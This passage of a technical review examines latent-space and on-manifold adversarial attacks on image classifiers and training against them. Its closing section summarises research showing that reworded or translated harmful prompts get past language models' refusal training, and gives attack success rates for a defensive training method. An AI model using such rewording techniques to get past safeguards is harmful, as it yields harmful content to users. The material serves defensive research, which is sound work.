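| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 42% | 85% | 65% |

Madan and colleagues present these results as a warning about errors within the distribution, but the results are also evidence about the link between vulnerability and test error. All seven networks learned from the same rendered images, so the differences in test error come mainly from their design and pretraining. The success rate of camera changes rises almost in step with test error. Each rate is based on batches of 20 images with ten repeats, so differences of a few points mean little, and the three transformers, which have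 the highest test errors, may be vulnerable for other reasons. The high rates are less surprising given that these networks make 14 to 34 times as many ordinary errors as the Squiggles network.

The search method could also explain part of the contrast. Madan and colleagues found that gradient descent struggled to find errors in their rendered scenes, which they attribute to the small number of camera and lighting settings. The latent attacks on FONTS and Squiggles relied on gradients, so they may have missed errors that a trial-and-error search would find.

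### What could decide between the outcomes

In Squiggles, the two classes touch. About 6% of the training images, or 4 million, lie very close to the true boundary, so training penalises a network that puts its own boundary in the wrong place. The spheres and boxes have an empty gap between the classes. In the boxes with 100 coordinates, for example, the coordinates of a random point add up to roughly 0, give or take 58, in the first box and about 3,000 in the second. At the corner of the first box nearest the second, they add up to 1,000. A network that switches class at a sum of 900 is wrong at that corner, but random points practically never come near it, so training does little to correct the mistake.

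The number of directions in which the data vary probably matters too. Points on the sphere vary equally in 500 directions. SineNet codes have 1,200 numbers, but that overstates how much the curves vary. About 95% of the waves complete fewer than 1.3 cycles over the stretch that the program draws, and their sum is smooth enough to describe almost exactly with about ten numbers for each of the two coordinates. If the effective number of dimensions is only about 20, Squiggles is comparable to the low-dimensional spheres, on which Gilmer and colleagues found no errors.

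Theory partly supports the idea that the shape of the data matters. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can be robust only if the data are concentrated on small parts of the input space, and that a stronger form of this condition is sufficient. But training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes occupy an ever smaller share of the input space as resolution rises, which should favour robustness, but the networks they trained became easier to attack. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) found that the robustness of the best classifiers on generated images fell far short of the theoretical limit.

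Training on the same dataset can produce either a robust or a vulnerable network. Madan and colleagues took a robust network trained on 100,000 points in 20-dimensional boxes and repeated its training with one thing changed at a time. The attack succeeded on 8% of inputs with a new sample of points, 22% with a new random order of training, and 99% with new starting weights.

Squiggles would allow a direct test of both features of the data. Removing every curve within a chosen distance of the true boundary would open a gap between the classes, and raising the frequencies of the waves would add directions of variation. If either change scattered errors among the easy curves while test error stayed low, it would show a condition under which low test error no longer protects typical inputs.

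## What an imperfect generator does to the evidence

The programs that draw the FONTS letters and the Squiggles curves define those datasets, so any image they draw from an allowed code belongs to the data. For handwriting and photographs, "on-manifold" means only that a trained generator produced the image. When a latent-space attack changes the classifier's answer, either the classifier or the generator may be at fault, and the success rate doesn't show which.

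### Four kinds of apparent success

Suppose an encoder turns an image of a seven into a code, an attacker shifts the code, and the decoder produces an image that the classifier no longer labels as a seven. This can happen in four ways.

| Apparent success | What happened to the seven | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine error | It became another natural seven, and the classifier gets it wrong | Rule out the other three |
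| Image outside the support | It gained a smear that no pen and scanner would produce | Compare it with real images |
| Changed label | It became a one, and the classifier correctly says "one" | Ask people, or compute the true label |
| Reconstruction error | The classifier already failed when the decoder redrew the seven without any shift | Run the attack with a budget of zero |

Genuine errors satisfy Definition 1 and count towards test error. Smeared images have zero probability under the data distribution, and if an image's true label has changed, the classifier has made no mistake. Misclassifying a redrawn seven is a real mistake if the image looks natural, but the attacker's shift played no part in finding it, so it is little evidence of how far a code must move to reach an error.

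For a linear generator, one can calculate what encoding and decoding do to an image. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, analyses probabilistic PCA, which finds the directions in pixel space along which the data vary most. It keeps the first q of these directions and treats variation in the rest as noise with an average variance of σ². Suppose an image differs from the average image by an amount a along a kept direction with variance λ. By their formulas, the redrawn image differs from the average by

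(1 − σ²/λ) · a

along that direction, and by nothing along the discarded ones. If λ is ten times σ², the redrawn image keeps 90% of the difference. If λ is twice σ², it keeps half. In photographs, the directions with little variance mostly carry fine detail, so the redrawn image is blurred before any attack begins. A classifier that relies on fine detail may already get it wrong.

### Missing images and rarely used codes

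A generator can also hide errors. Suppose some writers put a bar through their sevens, but the decoder never learned to draw it. The encoder then gives a barred seven the code of a plain one, and no small change to that code makes the decoder draw the bar. If the classifier often mislabels barred sevens, these mistakes count towards test error, but the attack can't find them.

The opposite problem arises when the decoder makes images from codes that real data rarely produce. A code of ten standard normal numbers typically has a length of about 3.2, as does a code of ten 1s. Changing every 1 to a 2 doubles the length to 6.3, and only about one random code in 60,000 is at least that far from the centre. Stutz and colleagues confined their search to the box from −2 to 2, which still includes this new code. Its image may look natural and keep its label, so a mistake on it can satisfy Definition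 1, but mistakes on such rare codes add almost nothing to test error. Real data can also leave gaps near the centre, because training only encourages the codes to follow a normal distribution.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, classifier A's test error is 8% and classifier B's is 2%. An attacker runs a latent-space attack on 1,000 images that each classifier had got right.

| Apparent successes | Classifier A | Classifier B |
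|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors | 160 | 40 |
| Images outside the support | 200 | 200 |
| Changed labels | 45 | 50 |
| Reconstruction errors | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 340 |

Genuine errors fall by three-quarters, as does test error, but the measured success rate falls only from 45.5% to 34%. The malformed and badly redrawn images fool both classifiers equally, so they add the same amount to both totals. Changed labels weaken the measured link between attack success and test error, because the more accurate classifier is better at recognising that a seven has become a one, and each correct answer is counted as a successful attack.

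A link can also appear where none exists. Suppose the attack cannot reach any genuine errors in either classifier, but A misclassifies 200 malformed images and B only 50. With the other two rows unchanged, the measured rates are 29.5% and 15%. The rate roughly halves as test error falls, even though none of the counted cases, except perhaps some of the redrawn images, is a mistake on a natural image. This is a realistic concern when researchers vary the size of the training set, because a network trained on 250 images is likely to do worse on every kind of image, including malformed ones.

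Images the generator can't produce can also exaggerate the link. An accurate classifier's remaining mistakes tend to be on unusual images, which are often the ones a generator draws worst. If the decoder can reach 150 of A's 160 genuine errors but only 10 of B's 40, a fourfold difference becomes a fifteenfold one. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the mixture, and we can't determine it from a success rate without a breakdown.

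### Signs of generator error in the original experiment

In the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, the generated CelebA faces were unrealistic, so the attack mainly tested how the classifier handles images from outside the support. If generator faults added a similar number of failures to every network, we would expect the loose relationship found on Fashion-MNIST.

Stutz and colleagues used a separate decoder for each class, but also tried a class-agnostic generator, a single VAE-GAN for all classes. They cut the latent budget η from 0.3 to 0.1 for this generator because the attack could now move from one class to another. Some labels still changed, so some digits lie very close to digits of another class in the shared latent space.

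The attack success rate still rose with test error when the generator was class-agnostic. If changed labels were the only cause, the success rate should have fallen as test error rose, because more accurate networks follow a change of label more reliably. The rise must have come from genuine errors or from malformed images that confuse weaker networks more.

FONTS helps to separate these explanations. Its exact generator introduces no reconstruction errors or smeared letters, yet the same trend appears. Researchers could also attack each network through both the exact and the learned FONTS generators. Comparing the results would show how many errors the learned generator adds or hides, if the two budgets allow similar changes to the letters.

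### Latent attacks that almost always succeed

Xiao and colleagues asked how much on-manifold examples contribute to networks' poor performance under attack. For MNIST and CIFAR, they trained conditional VAEs, generators that take both a class label and a code, then used PGD to change the code while keeping the label fixed. The table shows the accuracy of networks without adversarial training.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on the latent code |
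|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

If all these failures were genuine, low test error would offer little protection even on the manifold. The MNIST network mislabels about one new digit in 85, but the latent attack makes it mislabel roughly nine in ten. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than attacks that leave the manifold. But for these networks, the latent attack caused more errors than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two datasets for which they say their generator is not good enough.

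On CIFAR-10, even a small shift in the latent code blurred the image, so they kept the latent budget at 0.1. They don't report accuracy on images that the VAE reconstructed without any shift. This simple test would have been useful because a network trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones even without an attack. Without it, we can't tell how many of the errors behind the 3.41% accuracy came from reconstruction and how many came from the attack.

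The MNIST result depends heavily on the budget. Each code has ten numbers and the budget is 1, over three times the 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used. Xiao and colleagues don't state whether the budget limits the change to each number or the straight-line length of the whole shift. As a rough estimate, suppose again that the codes follow a normal distribution and that all errors lie beyond one flat boundary facing in a random direction. At the network's test error of 1.18%, about 63% of digits would be wrong or open to attack if the budget applies to each number, and about 10% if it applies to the total length. Under the per-number limit, much of the damage would therefore occur even if the network's errors all lay in one region.

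The same calculation for CIFAR-10, where the codes have 128 numbers, gives 31% under the looser limit and 10% under the stricter one, but after the attack the network misclassified 96.6% of the images. Either the network's errors are scattered through the latent space, or the generator causes many of them.

Some evidence suggests that changed labels are not the main explanation on MNIST. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on latent attacks classified 96.78% of digits correctly under such attacks, which would be difficult if many sevens had really become ones. However, the decoder may leave marks in its images that reveal the class. The same network classified 99.66% of digits correctly under a one-step latent attack, but only 98.63% of ordinary digits, so some redrawn digits must have been easier to classify than the originals.

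### Attacks along the principal directions of the data

Because the latent attack relies on a generator, Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't. For each class in CIFAR-10, they calculated the principal directions of the training images. These are 3,072 perpendicular directions in pixel space, ranked by how much the images vary along them. A step along a top direction might make one side of the picture slightly brighter, while a step along a bottom direction adds a fine pattern that hardly varies among real photographs.

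The attack adds a small combination of the chosen directions to the original photograph. The photograph never passes through a decoder, so there are no reconstruction errors. The attack is also unlikely to change the photograph's correct label. Xiao and colleagues state only one budget for this experiment, an L2 length of 0.5 for adversarial training. If the attack used the same budget, the typical change was about two of the 255 steps per colour value.

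The network classified 92.14% of the photographs correctly without an attack, and 5.27% when the attacker could use all directions. Accuracy was 12% when the attacker could use only the top 500 directions, and 22% with only the bottom 500. If networks failed only because attacks push images in directions where real data don't vary, attacks in the top directions should have reduced accuracy less.

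But the space spanned by the top directions is not the data manifold. If the data lie on a circle, their top two principal directions span the whole plane, so an attacker restricted to those directions can still move a point off the circle. Similarly, a faint blotch made from the top 500 directions may be something no camera would record. The experiment therefore rules out reconstruction errors and makes changed labels unlikely, but it can't distinguish genuine errors from images outside the support. The ten-point difference is also small compared with the fall of at least 70 points that each attack caused.

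The published figures for the adversarially trained network are inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues report its accuracy as 58.74% against attacks in the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% against attacks in the top 1,000. By these figures the bottom directions are more harmful, but they state the opposite in their heading and conclusions, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Both are also below the 73.22% they report for an attack unrestricted in direction. With equal budgets, a thorough unrestricted search would lower accuracy at least as much as a restricted one. Either the budgets differed or the unrestricted search was weak, so the comparison is poor evidence for either view.

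Xiao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that, for normally distributed classes, a latent attack raises the loss by an amount proportional to q, the number of latent dimensions. The loss here measures how improbable an altered input is under a fitted distribution, and it can rise while the predicted label stays the same. The theorem is a reason to expect more damage when data vary in many ways, but it doesn't show how often genuine errors occur.

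### Two readings of the results

One reading is that networks make many errors on the manifold, and that Stutz and colleagues found few on digits because their budget was small and digits are simple. Isoperimetric inequalities make this plausible for photographs, which vary in far more ways than digits. The principal-direction attack also supports this reading, because the attack works without a decoder. The other reading is that the generators cause most of the failures, and the blurred CIFAR images support it.

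Both readings are probably partly true, but the available figures don't show in what proportion. Running the latent attack with a budget of zero would remove the uncertainty about reconstruction errors. If accuracy on redrawn CIFAR-10 images were still close to 90%, the first reading would be much stronger. If it were close to 10%, the latent attack could have caused few additional errors.

Under either reading, the results don't show whether attack success falls with test error. Xiao and colleagues tested one ordinarily trained network per dataset for each attack, with a different generator and budget for most datasets, so they had no series of networks that differed only in test error. Their results do challenge the claim that on-manifold mistakes are rare near typical inputs when test error is low. But on-manifold attacks could succeed on most photographs today and still become less successful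 as networks improve.

### Photographs projected onto a generator's surface

The ImageNet row of the table needs separate treatment, because it repeats a result that Lin and colleagues had published in 2020 and is not an independent measurement. It also covers far less than the whole of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues selected 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs in ten broad categories, and trained a StyleGAN on the training photographs. For each photograph they then searched for the style code w, StyleGAN's intermediate latent code, whose image g(w) came closest to it:

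min over w of LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁.

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and the other term adds up the differences between pixel values. The redrawn images then replaced the photographs in both training and testing.

This removes reconstruction errors, because the redrawn images are now the data. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified 74.72% of the redrawn test images correctly. A latent attack that changed each number in the style code by at most 0.02 reduced this accuracy to 0.26%, so it succeeded on 99.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly. This is the best evidence so far that networks make many on-manifold mistakes on varied pictures, although the network's test error was not low even without the attack, at about 25%.

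A single StyleGAN generates all ten categories, so an attack could change an image's true label, and Lin and colleagues report no check that the labels are preserved. The small budget makes wholesale label changes unlikely, but how much a perturbation of 0.02 alters an image depends on the generator. Lin and colleagues also describe the dataset's manifold as exact, which it is, since it consists of every image g(w), but they don't know how the data are distributed over it. The redrawn photographs may occupy only part of the manifold, and an attack may move their codes into regions where no photograph's code would lie. Errors in those regions are on the manifold but add little to test error.

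Lin and colleagues also measured how far the redrawn images differ from real photographs. The network that scored 74.72% on redrawn test images scored 67.21% on the original photographs. With 7,200 images, a gap of 7.5 points is far too large to be chance. An adversarially trained network lost only 2.2 points, so the gap also depends on the classifier. Even a generator good enough to redraw thousands of photographs leaves a difference that affects ordinary accuracy, and an attacker may be able to exploit it further.

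### Checking labels and comparing attacks with natural mistakes

People can settle many of the doubtful cases. Researchers could mix attacked and unattacked images, ask people to name the object in each without showing them the intended label, and ask separately whether the picture looks real. With 400 attacked images, an estimate that 10% have changed their label would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether changed labels account for a tenth of the successes or half of them. But people can't see faint pixel patterns, so a picture that looks natural may still lie outside the support of the data distribution.

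Generators can produce such patterns themselves. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The simplest attack nudges each step to make the classifier more confident in a chosen wrong class. The resulting picture often looks almost the same as the one the model would have produced without the nudges, and the difference between them amounts to a regular adversarial perturbation. An attack through a powerful generator can therefore do much the same as an attack on pixels.

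To avoid this, Collins and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, because small rotations, crops and shifts disrupt most faint perturbations. They also steered the diffusion model towards pictures with features of both classes. For example, they asked for "banana" and "burger" together when they wanted the classifier to label a burger as a banana. They reasoned that many natural mistakes arise when a picture contains something typical of another class, as when a shark is lying on sand.

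They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare their pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. This measure compares the statistics of a neural network's features for two sets of images, and a lower number means the sets are more alike. Unattacked comparison images had a distance of 94.7 from ImageNet-A.

| Network under attack | Wrong class chosen at random | Wrong class similar to the true one |
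|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.3 | 95.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.2 | 98.9 |
| ViT-H | 93.5 | 96.2 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that their method reproduces natural mistakes more faithfully than plain classifier guidance does. Their results support this for random wrong classes on the first two networks, but only slightly for ViT-H, a large vision transformer. When the wrong class was similar to the true one, the attacked images were no closer to natural mistakes than the unattacked ones. They also acknowledge that random-class attacks on ViT-H introduced visible artefacts, which inflated the success rate.

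A more basic limitation is that the distance describes whole sets of images, so a set can move closer to ImageNet-A on average even if many of its images are malformed or show the wrong object.

They also argue that the attacks transfer well. Pictures made to fool ResNet-50 using a similar wrong class fooled it on 99.3% of attempts and fooled eight other networks on 45% to 72%, whereas PGD examples fooled the others at most 12% of the time. Natural images that fool one network also tend to fool others, so the result is consistent with genuine errors. It is equally consistent with pictures that actually show the "wrong" class, because any good classifier would recognise that class. Prompts that name both classes make such pictures more likely, and the main experiments included no human check of the labels. Malformed images might also confuse many networks at once.

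### When an inexact generator stays on the true support

Better generators should reduce the number of images outside the support, but training always leaves some error. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, explain why such errors can be less harmful than one might expect. They study generators that move a sample from noise to data in many steps, including diffusion models. A small error at each step changes the distribution of the finished images. When the data have a probability density ρ, the change at an image x, for very small errors, is proportional to

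−ρ(x) · S(x),

where S(x) adds up the effects of the errors along the path that leads to x. Where the data have no probability, ρ(x) is zero and so is the change. The generator may produce some real kinds of image too often and others too rarely, but to a first approximation it doesn't produce impossible ones.

This happens because the steps affect errors differently in different directions. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each step halves a sample's distance from the data manifold but doesn't change its position along the manifold. Learning errors add 0.01 in each direction at every step. After 100 steps, the distance from the manifold has settled at about 0.02, while the sample may have drifted by 1 along the manifold. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq prove that, under certain conditions, the directions most sensitive to error line up with the manifold. They also show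 how to compute this alignment for a trained generator, so researchers could check it before using the generator for an attack.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the experiments on digits and clothes. A VAE-GAN decoder generates the image in a single pass, without repeated steps that pull it back towards the data. The proof also concerns extremely small errors, whereas an attacker chooses the shifts or nudges that do the most damage. The faint perturbations that Collins and colleagues describe suggest that nudges of a practical size can overcome the pull towards the manifold. Even a generator that stays on the support may produce rare images too often. Mistakes on those images are genuine, but their frequency among generated images would overstate how much they contribute to test error.

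### Why projection failed as a defence

If regular adversarial examples lie off the manifold, an obvious defence is to replace each input with the nearest image that a generator can produce, and classify that image. A seven with grey corners would become an ordinary seven. Defense-GAN, a well-known example, used a GAN to do this. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), later researchers broke it by searching the images a generative model can produce for those that harmed the classifier most.

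Projection can't remove an adversarial image that is already on the generator's surface, because it leaves such an image unchanged. The guarantee that Fawzi and colleagues proved for this kind of defence has the same limit, because it only extends the robustness that a classifier already has on that surface. The ResNet-50 of Lin and colleagues has almost no robustness there.

The failure of Defense-GAN shows that an attacker can find images that a generator can produce and a classifier gets wrong. It does not show that these images lie on the data manifold, because an imperfect generator can also produce unnatural images, such as a smeared seven. The defence lets through a smeared seven as readily as a natural one if the generator can produce both. A more accurate generator would exclude more of the smeared sevens, but the defence would still let through every natural seven that the classifier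 gets wrong.

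## Whether training on on-manifold attacks lowers test error

If on-manifold mistakes are ordinary test errors, a network that learns to avoid them should make fewer mistakes on fresh images. On-manifold adversarial training tests this more directly than the correlation in the training-set experiment, because researchers can keep the same training images and change only how the network learns from them. A fall in test error supports the claim, provided that random changes of the same kind don't lower it just as much. If test error doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the generator may have produced unnatural images or changed their correct labels, or the mistakes may have been too rare for their removal to make a measurable difference.

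### Worst-case and random changes

On-manifold adversarial training has the same form as regular adversarial training, but it searches over shifts of the latent code instead of changes to the pixels:

min over w of the sum, for n = 1 to N, of max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ).

Here zₙ is the code of the nth training image, and the decoded image keeps the original label yₙ.

Stutz and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no generator, adversarial transformation training. It searches over six numbers t that move, shear, scale and rotate the image:

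min over w of the sum, for n = 1 to N, of max over ‖t‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(T(xₙ; t); w), yₙ),

where T(x; t) is the transformed image. The researcher must know in advance that such transformations keep the label. On FONTS the two methods coincide, because the same six settings generate the letters.

Random augmentation makes the same kinds of change as an on-manifold attack but picks ζ or t at random. The difference matters most when errors occupy very narrow intervals. For example, suppose the sevens differ only in slant, with z between 0 and 1 and η = 0.04. Each training image can be shifted across a range of slants 0.08 wide, so thirteen evenly spaced images cover the whole line. A network that classifies every slant within reach of those images correctly has zero test error. But a random shift lands in an error interval of width 0.0001 only about once in 800 tries, while an attack can get there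 in a few steps if the loss rises towards the error.

This covering argument works only when the data vary in few ways. On FONTS, if the code holds the settings in their original units, a budget of 0.3 covers about a fifth of the rotations and three-fifths of the shears around a typical letter. With ten standard normal latent numbers, the same budget around one image covers at most one code in two million, so 4,000 training images of one digit would cover at most about 0.2% of that digit's codes. Any large gain through such a generator must therefore come from what the network learns about images the attacker cannot reach.

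### Letters, digits and clothing

Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold adversarial training greatly lowered test error on FONTS when there were few training images, and that most of the benefit remained with a learned generator. The gain was smaller on EMNIST, and the learned generator brought little improvement on Fashion-MNIST.

Adversarial transformation training recovered the gain on Fashion-MNIST and lowered test error more than random transformations did. This comparison is the best support in these experiments for the claim that training on on-manifold attacks lowers test error. Both methods use the same knowledge of how an image may change, so the advantage comes from searching for the changes that the network handles worst. The recovered gain also suggests that the learned generator was the problem on Fashion-MNIST, since the network could still benefit from other hard examples.

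The gains through learned generators may also come from extra training data. Stutz and colleagues released one set of class-specific VAE-GANs per dataset but trained their classifiers on sets of many different sizes. If the generators were trained on more images than the classifiers, a classifier trained on 250 digits would have learned indirectly from thousands of others. Training on random latent shifts through the same generators would show how much of the gain came from this extra information.

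Test error rose slightly when the attacks used a single generator for all classes. Such a generator can turn a 7 into a 1, and training then teaches the network to label that 1 as a 7. This result is consistent with the claim about generalisation errors, because that claim covers only attacks that keep the true label.

On-manifold adversarial training did not make the networks harder to fool with regular attacks, even where it lowered test error.

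### From digits to photographs

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of training on other datasets, with mixed results. The table shows accuracy on unattacked test images.

| Dataset | Generator | Latent budget | Ordinary training | Training on latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE, 10 latent numbers | 1 | 98.82% | 98.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE, 128 latent numbers | 0.1 | 91.80% | 78.93% |
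| CIFAR-100 | VAE | 0.1 | 67.26% | 45.21% |
| ImageNet, ten categories | StyleGAN | 0.02 | 74.72% | 78.10% |

The change on MNIST is 19 more mistakes on 10,000 digits, which could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, test error rose from 8.2% to 21.1%. Regular adversarial training did less harm, with a test error of 19.28%.

Poor generator quality most likely caused the losses on CIFAR, because the network spent part of its training on blurred pictures unlike those in the test set. A smaller budget would not remove this blur, which comes from encoding and decoding the images. Comparing the budgets explains little, because a shift of 0.1 in one generator's code has no fixed relation to a shift of 0.02 in another's. Researchers could separate the effects of blur and budget by training one network on images encoded and decoded without any shift, then raising the budget in steps.

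Xiao and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks along the principal directions of the data, which need no decoder and cause no blur. The best accuracy was 96.17%, with the attack restricted to the top 100 directions. Attacks restricted to the bottom directions never improved on ordinary training. The size of the gain is uncertain because they report a clean accuracy of 92.14% for their ordinary network and 95.71% for the adversarially trained one, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. If they swapped the two figures, the gain is about half a point instead of four. On CIFAR-100, the method only matched ordinary training.

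A normalizing flow, a generator that can be inverted exactly, also avoids reconstruction errors. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) proposes flows for latent attacks because decoding an unshifted code returns the original image. But a flow needs as many latent numbers as there are pixel values. Its codes therefore cover the whole input space, including images far from the data, so a shifted code may decode to an unnatural picture.

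### One dataset behind the ImageNet gain

The ImageNet figures all come from Lin and colleagues, so they share the same dataset, network design and training recipe. Xiao and colleagues copied one pixel-attack figure for the latent-trained network from the wrong row, but this does not affect the comparison of clean accuracies. StyleGAN had redrawn every photograph in the dataset, so the result is closer to FONTS than to CIFAR.

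Lin and colleagues trained networks against latent attacks of two strengths, and also with a mixed method called dual manifold adversarial training. For each training image, the mixed method adds the worst loss from a latent shift to the worst loss from a pixel change of at most 4/255. The table lists each network's accuracy.

| Training | Redrawn images | Original photographs | Redrawn, latent attack | Redrawn, pixel attack |
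|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% | 0.26% | 0.00% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 71.08% | 7.23% | 38.88% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77% | 79.15% | 20.19% | 0.03% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 73.88% | 27.53% | 0.25% |
| Latent and pixel attacks | 77.96% | 74.72% | 20.53% | 37.86% |

Training on one-step latent attacks lowered test error on the redrawn images from 25.3% to 19.2%. With 7,200 test images, sampling error can't explain a difference of six points. But the networks trained for at most 20 epochs, so longer ordinary training might have closed part of the gap. Lin and colleagues also don't report results for a network trained on random latent shifts, so part of the gain may come from seeing more varied images, whether or not they are adversarial.

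The gain was even larger on the original photographs, which makes it less likely that the networks had only learned quirks of StyleGAN. Part of this gain probably arose because the networks became more tolerant of the differences between redrawn and real pictures. Training on pixel attacks also raised accuracy on the photographs, by almost four points, although it lowered accuracy on the redrawn images. A comparison with a network trained on the original photographs would show whether latent attacks improve on ordinary training with real data.

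Mixed training kept most of the benefits of both methods. Its test error was about three points below that of ordinary training, and its accuracy under pixel attack was only one point below that of training on pixel attacks alone. It also helped against some attacks absent from training. Against artificial fog placed to do the most damage, its accuracy was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% after training on pixel attacks alone. On CIFAR-10, where the generator was poor, adding regular attacks did not make up for bad latent ones: the mixed training of Xiao and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 79.21%, far below the 91.80% of ordinary training.

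### Fewer on-manifold mistakes at the same test error

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, five-step training produced the network most robust to latent attacks, but its test error was higher than with one-step training. Robustness and test accuracy diverged far more on MNIST, where Xiao and colleagues' latent training raised accuracy under latent attack from 10.74% to 96.78% without lowering test error.

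This is consistent with the claim that on-manifold mistakes are test errors, because thin errors can add a lot to on-manifold risk and very little to test error. In the earlier example of ten thin error intervals, removing all ten would lower on-manifold risk from 80.1% to zero but test error by only 0.1 percentage points, a change that sampling error could easily hide. The MNIST network also made only 118 mistakes, so it had little room to improve.

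Generator faults could also explain the MNIST result. If most successful latent attacks relied on digits that the generator had smeared or redrawn badly, training on them would teach the network to handle digits that never occur in the test set. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, test error is a poor measure of how much on-manifold vulnerability a training method removes.

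### Recent work with generated examples

Other researchers add ordinary generated images to the training set without attacking the network. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained every generator only on the classifier's own training images. They combined four kinds of generator with four network designs on six datasets. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were easier to distinguish from the real ones tended to help less. On CIFAR-10, the VAE's samples had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 113.9 from the training images, compared with at most 11.0 for the other three generators. This fits the view that the losses Xiao and colleagues found came from a poor generator rather than from latent training itself.

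Traditional augmentation, such as rotating, shifting and cropping, also achieved most of the largest gains that Kua and Song found. A study that compares latent attacks only with ordinary training can therefore overstate how much the generator helps.

A generator that makes more attractive pictures may be worse for training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures from different text-to-image models. A network trained on real ImageNet photographs classified 73.0% of real test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 45.5% with training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, and to 19.3% and 9.9% with pictures from the newer Flux-dev and Qwen models. Those networks still classified at least 95% of new pictures from their own generators correctly, so low test error on a generator's pictures does not guarantee low test error on photographs. *When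 Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that neural networks easily tell real images from photorealistic generated ones, which suggests that the two distributions have mostly separate supports. In that paper's experiments, however, error on generated images gave a rough indication of error on real ones.

Hard examples seem to train a classifier better than random ones from the same generator. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers entirely on pictures from a diffusion model. Whenever accuracy on a small set of real photographs stopped improving, they generated new pictures, steering the diffusion model towards ones the classifier was least certain about. On ImageNet, their classifiers were more accurate than those in earlier work, despite using an eighth as many generated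 pictures and 30% fewer training steps.

This method is related to on-manifold adversarial training, but it doesn't start from an existing image or limit the size of the latent perturbation, and it searches for images the classifier is uncertain about rather than ones it gets wrong. The diffusion model had also been trained on a large outside collection of photographs. The result supports the idea that searching for hard examples makes better use of a generator, but it doesn't show that the search adds anything beyond what the same amount of real data would provide.

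When the task is to detect AI-made images, an image generator supplies true on-manifold examples with certain labels, because every picture it produces is AI-made, however an attacker shifts the latent code. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trained a detector on latent attacks through one version of Stable Diffusion. Average accuracy on the test sets of GenImage, a benchmark of real and generated pictures, rose from 79.19% to 94.63%. Training on pixel attacks brought much smaller gains. This is a strong result for latent training, and reconstruction errors and changed labels can't account for it. However, GenImage includes pictures from other generators, so the gain reflects performance on new distributions as well as test error on the original one.

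### Ordinary prompts that fool language models

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about language models in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Hu and colleagues observe that adversarially trained models can withstand elaborate, optimised attacks and still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. They argue that the models fail on these prompts, which are natural text, because adversarial training uses a small, fixed set of prompts that covers the distribution poorly.

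Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons adversarial training can fail. The search for the worst change near each training prompt may be too weak, or the training prompts may leave out whole regions of likely text. Earlier methods worked mainly on the search. Hu and colleagues generate the missing prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Most language models generate text from left to right, so they predict a response from a prompt. A diffusion model can also start from the response and fill in a prompt that might have led to it.

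Their method, distributional adversarial training, works as follows.

1. For each kind of harmful request in a training collection, fix the opening of a harmful response and generate 1,000 prompts that fit it.
2. Try the prompts on the model under training, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. This gives 1,600 prompts in all.
3. Attack each prompt further by changing the numerical vectors that represent its words inside the model.
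4. Train the model to refuse under these attacks, while keeping its answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests, from a separate benchmark, for which an attack succeeded. A request counts under "Any attack" if at least one of five methods worked. One of the five, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model the same way the training method does.

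| Training | Llama 3 8B, any attack | Llama 3 8B, inpainting | Qwen2.5 14B, any attack | Qwen2.5 14B, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Attacks on word vectors (CAT) | 88% | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Attacks on words and word vectors (MixAT) | 77% | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 36% | 32% | 18% | 14% |

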